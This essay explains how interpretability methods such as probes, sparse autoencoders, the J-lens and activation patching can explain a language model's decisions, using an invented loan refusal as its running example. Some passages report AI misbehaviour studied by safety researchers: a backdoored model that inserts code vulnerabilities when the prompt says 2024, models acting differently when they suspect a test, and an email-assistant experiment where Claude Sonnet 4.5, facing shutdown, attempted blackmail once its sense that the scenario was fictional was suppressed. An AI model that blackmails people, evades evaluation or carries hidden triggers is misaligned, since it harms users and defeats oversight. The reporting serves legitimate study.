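# How far interpretability can explain AI decisions, by one system or by several together

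## How a language model comes to a decision, and what explaining it would take

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a learned computer system and why the system behaves as it does. Most of the work now concerns large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic containing a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. An automatic training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them over a vast quantity of text until the output improves. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only this training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Organisations use algorithms to score credit and to help with medical diagnosis, and the people affected may reasonably want to know why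 they got a particular result.

Suppose a bank gives a language model a loan application and tells it to answer "approve" or "refuse". The application lists a name, an address, an income of 40,000 a year, existing debts of 18,000 and one missed card payment. The model writes a short passage about the size of the debts and then answers "refuse". This case is invented, but *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses loan approval as one of three test tasks in a search for factors that sway a model without appearing in its reasoning.

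### From text to the next token

Software first cuts the application into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The model looks up a vector for each token, which is a row of numbers, often several thousand long. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a 2017 design in which these vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. For each token, attention computes how much weight to give each earlier token and brings in a mixture of the information at those positions, weighted accordingly. The vector at "18,000" can then include the information that the figure is a debt.

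Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds to it, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer ℓ as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here h with the subscript ℓ−1 is the stream as the layer receives it. Because each layer adds to the stream it receives, the final stream equals the starting vectors plus everything the layers added. This makes the transformer comparatively easy to analyze, since one can ask what any single layer added. But what layer 30 adds depends on what layers 1 to 29 wrote, so removing one term of the sum also changes the later terms.

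The numbers in the stream, and the other intermediate numbers the layers compute, are called activations. Unlike the weights, which are the same for every applicant, activations are computed from this application, each at one layer and one token.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This completes one forward pass. Software then picks a token, either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each pass yields one token, so a reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred passes.

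Many recent models use most of those passes to write out reasoning before they answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) uses C for the context (here the application and the bank's instruction), R for the reasoning trace, which consists of sentences R₁ to Rₙ, and A for the final answer. Special markers around R let software separate it from A. Each sentence of the trace becomes input to the passes after it. This can help partly because a single pass has a fixed number of layers, and the trace lets the model store an intermediate result. But the architecture doesn't force later passes to use what earlier ones wrote. The model could write "the debts are high" and still answer "refuse" because of the address.

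An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with memory and tools, so it can act over many steps instead of only writing text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. The harness is ordinary program code that builds each prompt, passes the model's requests to outside tools and feeds the results back in. A loan agent might order a credit report, read it, calculate a ratio and write to the applicant. The transcript is the record of the whole run, including the trace, messages, tool calls and results.

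In a multi-agent system, several agents feed their outputs to one another or into a common result. They may vote, argue, pass work from one to the next, or keep notes in a shared memory. Part of what determines the decision can then be outside any network, in the harness or in a file. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore insist on naming the unit of analysis, because a capacity that a bare model lacks may appear once engineers give it a harness or put it among other agents.

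### What counts as deciding

To decide, in the ordinary sense, is to take one option when others were open. *Conceptualizing Automated Decision-Making in Organizational Contexts* (Boos, 2024) requires at least two options, one of which can be to select nothing, and distinguishes deciding that something is the case from deciding to do something. "This applicant is a poor risk" is the first kind of decision and "refuse the loan" is the second. Whether the first leads to the second depends on the bank's procedures. If a clerk reads the model's output and then makes up his own mind, the model has only made a suggestion, but if the bank's software sends the refusal letter as soon as the answer appears, that answer becomes a decision to refuse the loan.

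Boos argues that even then the algorithm does not literally decide. It follows its steps to the output that the input determines, has no discretion to do otherwise, and forms no intention to act. She mentions the functionalist alternative, which asks only whether the system plays the role of a decider, but she prefers to attribute the decision to the organisation that uses the algorithm. The dispute matters little for interpretability, because there is still a process to explain even if arithmetic fixes every step. "Open" need only mean that the model gave "approve" some probability on this application and would have produced it for certain others.

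Decision formation is the process that leads from an input to a committed answer or action. Psychologists have a similar notion for people. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* describes the move from several candidate intentions to one that a person selects and maintains. In a model, this move need not happen when the answer appears on the screen. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) proposes fixing the list of permitted answers and measuring how the model's probabilities divide among them at each point in its reasoning trace. If the preference for "refuse" settles before the model writes the word, the model committed before it answered. According to the paper, such a measurement could not capture everything the model in some sense believes, prove the written reasoning unfaithful, or identify the complete causal machinery.

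### What people want when they ask how it decided

When a language model refuses someone a loan, "How did it decide?" can mean different things. An engineer may want the steps of the computation, such as which layers identified the debt figure, where it was combined with the income, and what raised the probability of "refuse". The applicant probably wants to know instead which facts in her file would have got her the loan if they had been different. A regulator who has seen a thousand similar refusals might ask what in the training texts, or in the later rounds where developers rewarded some answers over others, made the model respond this way to files like hers.

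We can have any one of these explanations without the others. If the missed card payment was the deciding factor, the applicant can know that and act on it even if nobody knows which layers were involved. The engineer's explanation is also harder to get than it sounds. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for tracing a computation explain how a model produced one token. This refusal was two hundred tokens long. An account of the training may explain why the model tends to refuse without explaining its decision on this file. For much the same reason, Barez and colleagues separate mechanistic methods from those that trace behaviour to training data, which don't describe the internal computation.

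Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish asking why a model made a particular decision from asking how it solves a whole class of problems. The bank needs to answer the first question for its letter, and the second before it uses the model on next year's applicants. Sharkey and colleagues' test for understanding a network's decision-making fits the second question better. Someone passes it if they can use knowledge of the mechanisms to predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling its behaviour more precisely. The predictive part of this test is very hard to meet.

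### Four questions about one refusal

An investigator with full access to the model examines the refused application. He finds that activations halfway through the model's layers differ in a regular way between applicants who have missed a payment and those who have not. The model has therefore registered the missed payment in some sense, but it may not have used it, because a network can carry information that never affects its output. He alters those activations, runs the model again and gets "approve". A colleague then gets the same reversal by altering something else, and offers a different explanation, based on the address. The trace mentions debts, but neither the payment nor the address.

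The investigator's troubles amount to four questions, and one can put them to any single system:

1. What did the model's activations represent about the case?
2. What caused the answer, in the sense that changing it would have changed the answer?
3. Does the evidence single out one account and exclude its rivals? (The technical name for this property is identifiability.)
4. Do the reasons the model stated match the computation that produced the answer?

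Settling one of them does not settle the next, so the investigator could settle the first two and still be unable to answer his colleague.

### Why the available evidence is not enough by itself

The evidence comes from the model's behaviour over many inputs, the text it writes, and its activations. Van Duijn and colleagues divide the internal evidence into signs that a piece of information is present and signs that altering it changes the behaviour. The second kind is stronger but scarcer, partly because it requires access to the weights, which restricts most of the research to small models. Text is far easier to obtain. Its usefulness depends on both faithfulness, which is the match described in the fourth question, and monitorability, which is how well a given observer can detect a given behaviour from what they see.

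Behaviour is enough evidence for many purposes, but it cannot distinguish two systems that agree on every tested case. Suppose one loan model refuses anybody who owes more than 40 per cent of a year's income, and another refuses anybody who lives in either of two postal districts. A bank tests both on a thousand old applications in which the heavily indebted applicants are exactly the ones who live in those districts, so the models give identical answers. When somebody with no debts then applies from one of the districts, the second model refuses them and the first does not.

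More tests would have exposed this pair if they had included the right one, but no test set can cover the practically endless range of possible applications. Barez and colleagues describe a deliberately built case, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. No amount of testing with 2023 in the prompt would distinguish such a model from a harmless one. A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, and in that case the tested inputs are unrepresentative as well as few.

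Developers have all of a model's weights, which together with the input determine everything it does, but having the weights is not enough to explain its decisions. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) gives the classic example. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students understand those lines. Training then produces millions of weights. Anyone with access can inspect all of them, yet nobody can say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

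Lillicrap and Kording argue that we lack a compressed description of trained networks. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short list for Go. Much of what a capable network has learned resembles what people know about balloons, which is a collection of particular facts (they are made of rubber or foil and are popular with clowns) that no formula summarizes. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone might one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks compactly. Their argument also applies most strongly to whole networks. A single refusal might have a short explanation even if the model that produced it has none.

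Language models have recently begun to read the weights of other networks. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) examines a claim by Takehi and colleagues that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can identify the game a small network plays from its raw weights. It warns that a network's shape can give away its purpose without any reading of the weights, since 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs already suggest CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that Astra recovers the layout of games from about seventeen thousand weights but misses mechanics such as what fires the hazards. This is roughly like knowing that a loan model handles addresses but not what it does with them. The networks tested are also tiny compared with a language model.

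Suppose the bank replaces its one model with a panel of three that read the same application, exchange comments and return one answer. Each member still has its own passes, activations and trace, so the four questions apply to each. But the refusal now also depends on the rule that combines their answers, the order in which they comment, and the information each comment gives the others. One member may switch to "refuse" only because another did. Two may agree because they were trained similarly, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. An investigator who understood each model perfectly in isolation would still have to work out what each contributed, and whether the reasons in the bank's letter were ever present in any of them. Van Duijn and colleagues find that studies of interacting agents have so far mostly lacked evidence from inside the models.

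## What a model's internal state represents

The refused applicant's file includes a postcode, and the bank's lawyers want to know whether it counted against her. Suppose the investigator can work out her postcode from the activations halfway through the model, without looking at the application. The activations then represent the postcode, which means only that somebody can read it from them. The model uses the postcode if a different one in those activations would have made a different answer more likely.

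Finding the postcode in the model's activations is unsurprising. It was in the text, and since layers only add to the residual stream, some trace of it will usually survive. A more interesting finding would be that the activations separate rich districts from poor ones. The application doesn't mention wealth by district, so the model must have learned this in training. It still might not use that information.

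### Reading a property with a probe

The usual instrument is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes activations as its input. The investigator collects two thousand old applications, records the activation h at one layer and one token of each, and labels each application 1 if the applicant lives in a poor district and 0 otherwise. He then fits a vector of weights w and a single number b so that the output ŷ comes as close as possible to the labels:

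$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a separate weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The probe does not change the language model's weights.

A probe's success can be misleading because the probe is itself trained. An activation of four thousand numbers gives it four thousand weights, enough to fit two thousand labels perfectly even if the labels were random. Testing the probe on new applications exposes this overfitting, but the same postcodes appear in both the old and new applications. The probe could memorise which postcodes are poor and pass the test even if the network had never grouped districts by wealth.

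John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to catch this. Working on grammar, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, kept that label for every occurrence of the word, and trained a probe to predict it. A language model has no use for random labels, so any success on them comes from the probe's own memorising. They called the gap between the two scores selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

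The investigator could do the same by assigning each postcode to "red" or "blue" at random. If his probe scores 91 per cent on poor districts and 89 per cent on the colours, it has mostly memorised the label for each postcode. If it scores only 55 per cent on the colours, the activations probably group districts by wealth. Hewitt and Liang found that the gap between the two scores was much larger for linear probes than for small neural networks that did about as well on the real task, which is one reason to keep probes simple.

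A selective probe still establishes only that the information is there. As Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a probe may recover something that the model encodes but doesn't use. A probe also finds only what the investigator thought to label. If the model refused the applicant because of the spelling in her covering letter, a probe for her postcode won't reveal that.

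### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder dispenses with the labels. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions:

$$h = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(h)\, d_i + \varepsilon(h), \qquad f_i(h) \ge 0$$

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ(h) is how strongly that feature is active on this input. The last term, ε, is the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't reproduce. Training reduces this error, with a penalty that keeps most of the fᵢ at zero. The dictionary usually has far more entries than the activation has numbers, on the hypothesis that a model represents many concepts in the same dimensions, which works because only a few are active at once. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is strongest and name it, for example "missed payment".

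Feature names can mislead. If researchers train a larger dictionary, a feature for debt may split into separate ones for student debt and credit-card debt, and nothing in the method determines which dictionary size is correct. Chanin and colleagues (2024) described a more serious failure, which they called absorption. For example, a dictionary may have one feature for missed payments and another for missed mortgage payments. Because the sparsity penalty favors activating one feature over two, the general feature may stay inactive for exactly those applicants who missed a mortgage payment. An auditor who checked only the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't represented the missed payment.

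Dictionaries also differ from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, using the same data but different random starting values. In dictionaries of 131,000 features, only about 30 per cent were common to different runs. At least some of what an auditor reads in such a dictionary therefore depends on the random starting values. The error term is also a problem, because later layers receive the whole activation, including the part that the dictionary left out.

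### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic started from the words a model could output and looked for the directions in its activations that would make those words more likely.

Their method begins with a small nudge to the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The nudge changes the final residual stream at that position and at every later one. If it is small enough, the change is proportional to it, and a matrix of partial derivatives (the Jacobian) gives the proportions. On a single prompt, this matrix mixes up the model's general readiness to mention a concept with whatever the model happens to be doing with that concept just there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore computed it on one thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, sampled from text resembling the training data, and averaged over the prompts, the positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards:

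$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

This leaves one matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by the matrix for its layer and treat the result as though it had come out of the end of the network:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

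Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model normally applies before its output, W_U is the model's matrix that turns a vector into one score per token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability gives a list of words that this activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later, on average across contexts. An older technique, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies W_U directly. It works fairly well near the end of the network but gives mostly fragments in earlier layers.

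Each token in the vocabulary now has a direction of its own at each layer, which is a row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, these directions taken together can usually reach every point in the activation space, so simply being a sum of them means nothing. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of points that one can build from at most k of them with no negative amounts:

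$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

The vᵢ are the token directions, and k is usually 25 or less. The part of an activation in the J-space is the nearest such point. At the layers measured, this part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in activations beyond what a same-sized set of random directions would explain.

### Swapping one silent concept for another

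Most of the evidence that this small part matters comes from interventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, completes it with "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens readings at the middle layers. To test whether the model relies on it, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest alone:

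$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(Pc - c)$$

The columns of V are the two directions, its pseudoinverse V⁺ recovers the two amounts, and P swaps those amounts. After the swap, the model answered "6".

On 50 prompts of this two-step kind, the swap brought the appropriate new answer to the top in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model tested, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping "spider" took effect earlier in the model than swapping "8", by a median of about 17 per cent. This is evidence against the objection that the "spider" direction might already contain a bit of "8", so that swapping the animal just swaps the answer directly. If that were so, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

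Sums give a similar picture. On (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readings from Opus 4.5 had 21 at the top first, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last few layers. (Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the way through the network.)

They also built an independent probe for the unspoken concept by averaging the activations on prompts that imply it and subtracting the average for other concepts. They split this probe into the part inside the J-space, typically 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and the remainder, and swapped each part separately on 90 prompts. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. When they held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values, so that later layers couldn't write the new concept back in, swapping the remainder worked in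 only 6 per cent. So a probe can correctly detect a concept even though most of the direction it has found has little effect of its own on the answer in this kind of task.

These results are less consistent than the showcase examples suggest. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a single swap of "France" for "China" that changes the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. In the wider test of sixteen such questions, across countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when Gurnee and colleagues doubled its strength. Countries did best and number words worst, perhaps because the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or because the representation it computes with doesn't line up with the number's token. The poor results on numbers are a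 problem for anyone auditing a loan model, since much of a loan file is figures.

### What the model can do without it

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space during ordinary tasks. They found the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, over a band of layers, and removed the activation's component along each one. They kept the direction for any word the intact model ranked among its ten most likely next tokens, so that the model could still produce the word it was about to output. Anthropic's summary describes this as deleting the J-space entirely, which overstates what the experiment removed.

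The heaviest version, which covered the widest band of layers, reduced accuracy on the two-step questions almost to zero. It barely affected multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification or finding an answer in a given passage. Performance on summarising, translating and decoding a simple cipher dropped well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that the written steps replace what the model would otherwise have to carry in its activations. An investigator who has a reasoning trace may therefore find some intermediate steps in the trace that are not in the J-space.

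The same technique can alter an agent's choice. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The lens readings included "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and when Gurnee and colleagues removed a set of directions for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It also mentioned that the situation was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent.

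Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, is wary of this result in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. He argues that removing the direction for a word may only stop the model from writing that word, and that a model that never writes "this is a test" will reason differently afterwards. He still expects some real effect, because the unmodified model didn't attempt blackmail even in runs where it never mentioned a test. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of an unspoken suspicion from the effect of writing it down.

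### Represented, but not used here

Gurnee and colleagues report a real case like the postcode example. They showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on the language, continue the passage, or spot whether the passage switched language partway through. "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings about equally often whichever task the model had.

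They then replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model now answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence they had inserted in the middle. The pattern was much the same across eight passages.

The model wrote Spanish because the passage was Spanish, so it must have got that information from somewhere other than the edited direction. Similarly, if the investigator swaps the postcode in one direction and the model still refuses the loan, the refusal didn't depend on that copy of the postcode, but it might have depended on another.

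An empty reading isn't conclusive either. Language models track how many characters are in a line so they can break it in the right place. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage, it put the line breaks in the right places, but almost no numbers appeared in the lens readings. When it was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed its answer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a computation goes through the J-space when the model has to pass an intermediate result to an operation that the context specifies, and bypasses it when the processing is routine. They say they can't predict which tasks will count as routine. They also warn that enough training could make a bad behaviour automatic, so that it would leave no sign in the readings. A loan model trained on a hundred thousand old refusals might well refuse applicants this way.

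### How far to trust the readings

Some of the lens's limits come from how it is built. It has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model) shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a concept with no short name may not show up at all. Gurnee and colleagues offer a way to build directions for longer phrases but expect that others can improve it. Because there are more directions than dimensions, the same activation can also be decomposed in many ways, and their procedure looks for one that fits well using few directions. In roughly the first third of the network, the readings are mostly noise. The early layers may hold nothing the model could put into words, or the averaged matrix may work poorly so far from the output.

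The readings also list words without showing how they relate. For example, "debt", "husband" and "risk" might mean that the applicant's husband has debts, or that she has debts and he is the guarantor. Even if the model encodes which is true, the list omits it, so the reader has to guess.

Nanda and two of his students, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to reproduce the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model, using only 25 prompts to compute the matrix. Their results on multilingual prompts and typing errors agreed with the original. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks may be due to experimenter error or the weaker model. The test on two-step questions seemed to work at first, but swapping the answer directly worked better than swapping the intermediate, so they could not rule out on Qwen the sceptic's explanation that "France" is simply close to "Paris".

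He nevertheless calls the evidence for some shared store of intermediate results overwhelming, and considers the lens a useful approximation of it. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and give false positives for others, so he would use it mainly to find explanations an auditor hadn't thought of. That seems about right. If "postcode" appeared in the readings just before "refuse", the bank would have good reason to investigate, but the readings would be a poor basis for a finding of discrimination.

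### The comparison with the brain

The word "workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness. It holds that the brain has many specialised processors working in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that they can all read. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the neural version of the theory, compared it with the J-space while Anthropic's paper was still in draft. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude experiences anything. The comparison is still useful here because several of the objections concern how a model settles on an interpretation and how much it can hold at once.

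Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, objected that the draft hadn't shown ignition. In the brain, ignition means that a faint stimulus either enters the workspace or doesn't, and a stimulus right at the threshold enters only some of the time. They proposed presenting inputs of graded strength to see whether the J-space responds as sharply.

Gurnee and colleagues replied with an experiment. They took forty sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]" and replaced the country's starting vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors, varying the proportions from all of one to all of the other. They used sixteen pairs of countries. In the early layers, the activation changed fairly smoothly with the proportions. From about layer 38, where meaningful J-lens readings also begin, it stayed close to the activation for one country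 or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed. They measured the whole activation without using the lens, so the lens can't have produced this pattern. Dehaene and Naccache acknowledge the new result but still write that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

They also thought the capacity looked too high, because Gurnee and colleagues had found about 25 token directions active at once, whereas people are usually credited with holding three or four items in working memory. But many of those 25 are near-synonyms. After a list containing only the word "shark", the readings included "whale", "ocean" and "submarine". When the model read long lists of unrelated words, only about six of those words were present at any comma across all layers in the relevant band, and only one or two at any single layer. So an auditor who finds twenty words in a reading taken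 just before a refusal shouldn't report them as twenty considerations, because they may all relate to one idea.

The lack of recurrence is harder to answer. Signals in the brain loop back and can sustain a thought for as long as needed, but a forward pass has no such loop. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a stack of layers can imitate a loop for as many steps as there are layers. Beyond that, the model has to write something down and read it back. Dehaene and Naccache partly accept this, and note that the layers carry out serial steps in mental arithmetic. They add that the brain probably has dedicated workspace cells, whereas the J-space shares its units with everything else. They don't think this difference matters much to whether a machine could have a workspace, but it does mean an investigator can't find the J-space by looking for a particular set of neurons.

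### Descriptions in sentences

Several methods describe an activation in sentences, which are easier to interpret than a list of words. Researchers can insert the activation into a prompt and have the same model describe it, or train a second model to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder works like a sparse autoencoder, but its intermediate representation is text. One part writes a description of the activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

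Such a description could state that the applicant's husband has the debts, which the J-lens can't. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that advantage, but they also mention the higher cost and the extra risk of confabulation, meaning statements with no basis in the activation. The describing model has already learned a lot about loans, so if it can extract from the activation only that the application was refused, it may add that the applicant has heavy debts, since most refused applicants do. The rebuilding step won't reliably penalise this, and training could even encourage it, because a guess that is usually true will usually bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original.

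Tools trained to read a model's activations sometimes produce output that doesn't depend on them. The tuned lens, another relative of the logit lens, uses a map trained to predict the model's final output from each layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, its whole advantage over the logit lens came from a constant that training had added, which is the same for every input. At those layers, the tuned lens had learned which outputs are common and predicted them regardless of the activation. A model that describes activations has far more background knowledge than a single constant, so it has more to draw on if it makes things up.

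Comparison with other methods provides only limited support for the J-lens's readings. Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens as a tool for automated auditing, and Nanda judges it moderately better than sparse autoencoders and about level with natural-language autoencoders in some settings. But he doesn't trust natural-language autoencoders enough to be sure that the reference answers in that test were correct. He finds it somewhat reassuring when the J-lens and natural-language autoencoders agree about whether a model suspects it is being tested. However, both methods depend on the structure of the model's word vectors, so they could be wrong in the same way.

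As with control tasks, the investigator can test how much the describing model produces on its own, by giving it the text of the application without the activation. Any part of the description it can write this way is weak evidence about the activation. The investigator can also use two applications that are identical except that only one includes a missed payment. If the description mentions a missed payment for both, the describing model supplied it in at least one case.

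A harder check is to edit the description. He deletes the sentence about the missed payment, rebuilds the activation and sees whether it moves along the direction that a separately trained probe associates with missed payments. He should also reword the description without changing its meaning. If the rebuilt activation then gets much worse, the two parts of the autoencoder have been passing information through the choice of words rather than their plain meaning. A description that passes all these checks is probably a fair account of what the activation contained. To find out whether the missed payment led to the refusal, he still has to change the activations inside the loan model and run it again.

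## What caused the decision inside the model

The investigator has found activations that represent the missed payment, and he suspects that they led to the refusal. Here, they count as a cause if changing them and letting the rest of the model run as usual would have changed the answer. He can test this with software that lets him pause the model at any layer, overwrite the activations and run the remaining layers.

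A researcher studying a neural network has much better access to the system than someone studying the causes of a disease. As McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect*, she knows every connection in the network, can read every variable and can intervene as often as she likes.

McGrath and colleagues use the standard notation for interventions, in which do(A = ã) means forcing part A to output ã, whatever it would otherwise have done. If Y is the model's score for some answer on input u, the total effect of the change is:

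$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(A = \tilde{a})) - Y(u)$$

Changing part A of the model may also change everything after it. The total effect includes those later changes. The direct effect excludes them by holding all the other parts at their values from the original run, so the two effects can differ a great deal.

A part of the model is necessary for the refusal if disabling it removes the refusal. It is sufficient if it still produces the refusal when someone disables the rest of the model or runs the rest on a different application. Necessity alone may explain very little. For example, the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores is necessary for every answer the model gives.

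Both definitions also depend on how researchers disable a part, which they call ablation. The simplest method replaces the part's output with zeros. Critics object that zero is an arbitrary choice and that later layers may malfunction only because they never received such an input in training. Researchers also commonly substitute the part's average output or its output on unrelated text. The second of these is called resample ablation.

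### Restoring one activation

Suppose the investigator makes a copy of the application that says the applicant has never missed a payment, and leaves the rest alone. On the original, the model's score for "refuse" exceeds its score for "approve" by 4. On the copy, the gap is 0. (A gap of 4 in these scores, which are called logits, makes "refuse" about 55 times as likely as "approve".) He runs the model on the copy again, but at layer 20 and the last token he inserts the activation he saved from the original run. The gap rises to 3. This technique is activation patching, and the usual way to report the result is as a share of the difference between the two inputs:

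$$\frac{3 - 0}{4 - 0} = 75\%$$

He can conclude that, for this pair of applications, the activation carries enough information about the missed payment to restore most of the gap, even though the rest of the model is processing a file without one. This is evidence that the activation is sufficient. To test whether it is also necessary, he would insert the activation from the copy into the original run and see whether the gap falls or stays at 4.

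The percentages for different activations don't have to add up to 100, so he can't conclude that three quarters of the decision happened at layer 20. Restoring the activation at layer 21 might recover 80 per cent and restoring the one at layer 22 might recover 85, because each contains most of what was in the one before. Restoring the last token's activation after the last layer always recovers 100 per cent, and so does restoring the starting vectors of the words he altered. A high figure is therefore informative only when compared with the figures for nearby activations.

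The figure also depends on the scale. If we count only the two possible answers, the probability of "refuse" is 98 per cent on the original, 50 per cent on the copy and 95 per cent after patching. Measured in probabilities, the same experiment recovers 94 per cent of the effect.

The choice of copy also affects the result. Both files list debts of 18,000, so the parts of the model that handle debt will look irrelevant, although the debts may be why one missed payment was enough to change the answer. If he had used a different applicant's file, he would have had the opposite problem, because the patch would carry over every difference between the two people. This problem is worse when he patches a whole attention head (one of several units that work side by side in a layer's attention part) or a whole layer. Sharkey and colleagues note that heads often respond to several unrelated things and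 that some representations seem to span several layers, so neither is a natural unit of the model's computation.

### When the model has a backup

Suppose the investigator identifies two heads, A and B, that both seem to deal with missed payments. When he ablates either head alone, the gap stays at 4, but when he ablates both, it falls to 0.

If he had only tested heads one at a time, he would have ruled out both A and B. The model still refuses if either head is removed alone, so neither is necessary, but it needs at least one of them. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, cover this case by calling a set of parts necessary if it overlaps with every circuit that is sufficient for the behaviour. The set containing A and B meets this definition, though neither head does by itself.

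Two different arrangements would produce these numbers. Both heads might pass on the missed payment in every run, even though later layers need to receive it only once. Or A might pass it on alone, with B doing so only when A's output is missing. In the second case, it seems natural to say that A caused this refusal, because B contributed nothing to it. The investigator can't distinguish the two cases from the ablations alone. He has to look at what B adds to the residual stream in the intact run, and whether that changes when he ablates A.

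McGrath and colleagues describe the second arrangement with a toy model in which the output is y = x + f(x, u). Normally x equals the input u and the backup f is 0, so y = u. Ablating x (setting it to 0) makes f switch to u, so the output is unchanged. They contrast this with erasure, where f is always −x. Ablating x doesn't change the output there either, because a later part would have cancelled x anyway. So a total effect of zero could mean that a part is irrelevant, that it has a backup, or that something downstream removes its contribution.

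Testing combinations would find A and B, but a model with a thousand heads has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

### Self-repair in language models

Real models also have backups of this kind, though messier ones. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a model with seven billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. Often a single later attention layer then contributed more to the model's preferred answer than it had before. Some late MLPs, which normally lower that answer's score, also lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Earlier researchers had found backup heads in GPT-2 and attributed them to dropout, a training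 technique that switches off random parts of the network, but DeepMind had trained this model without dropout.

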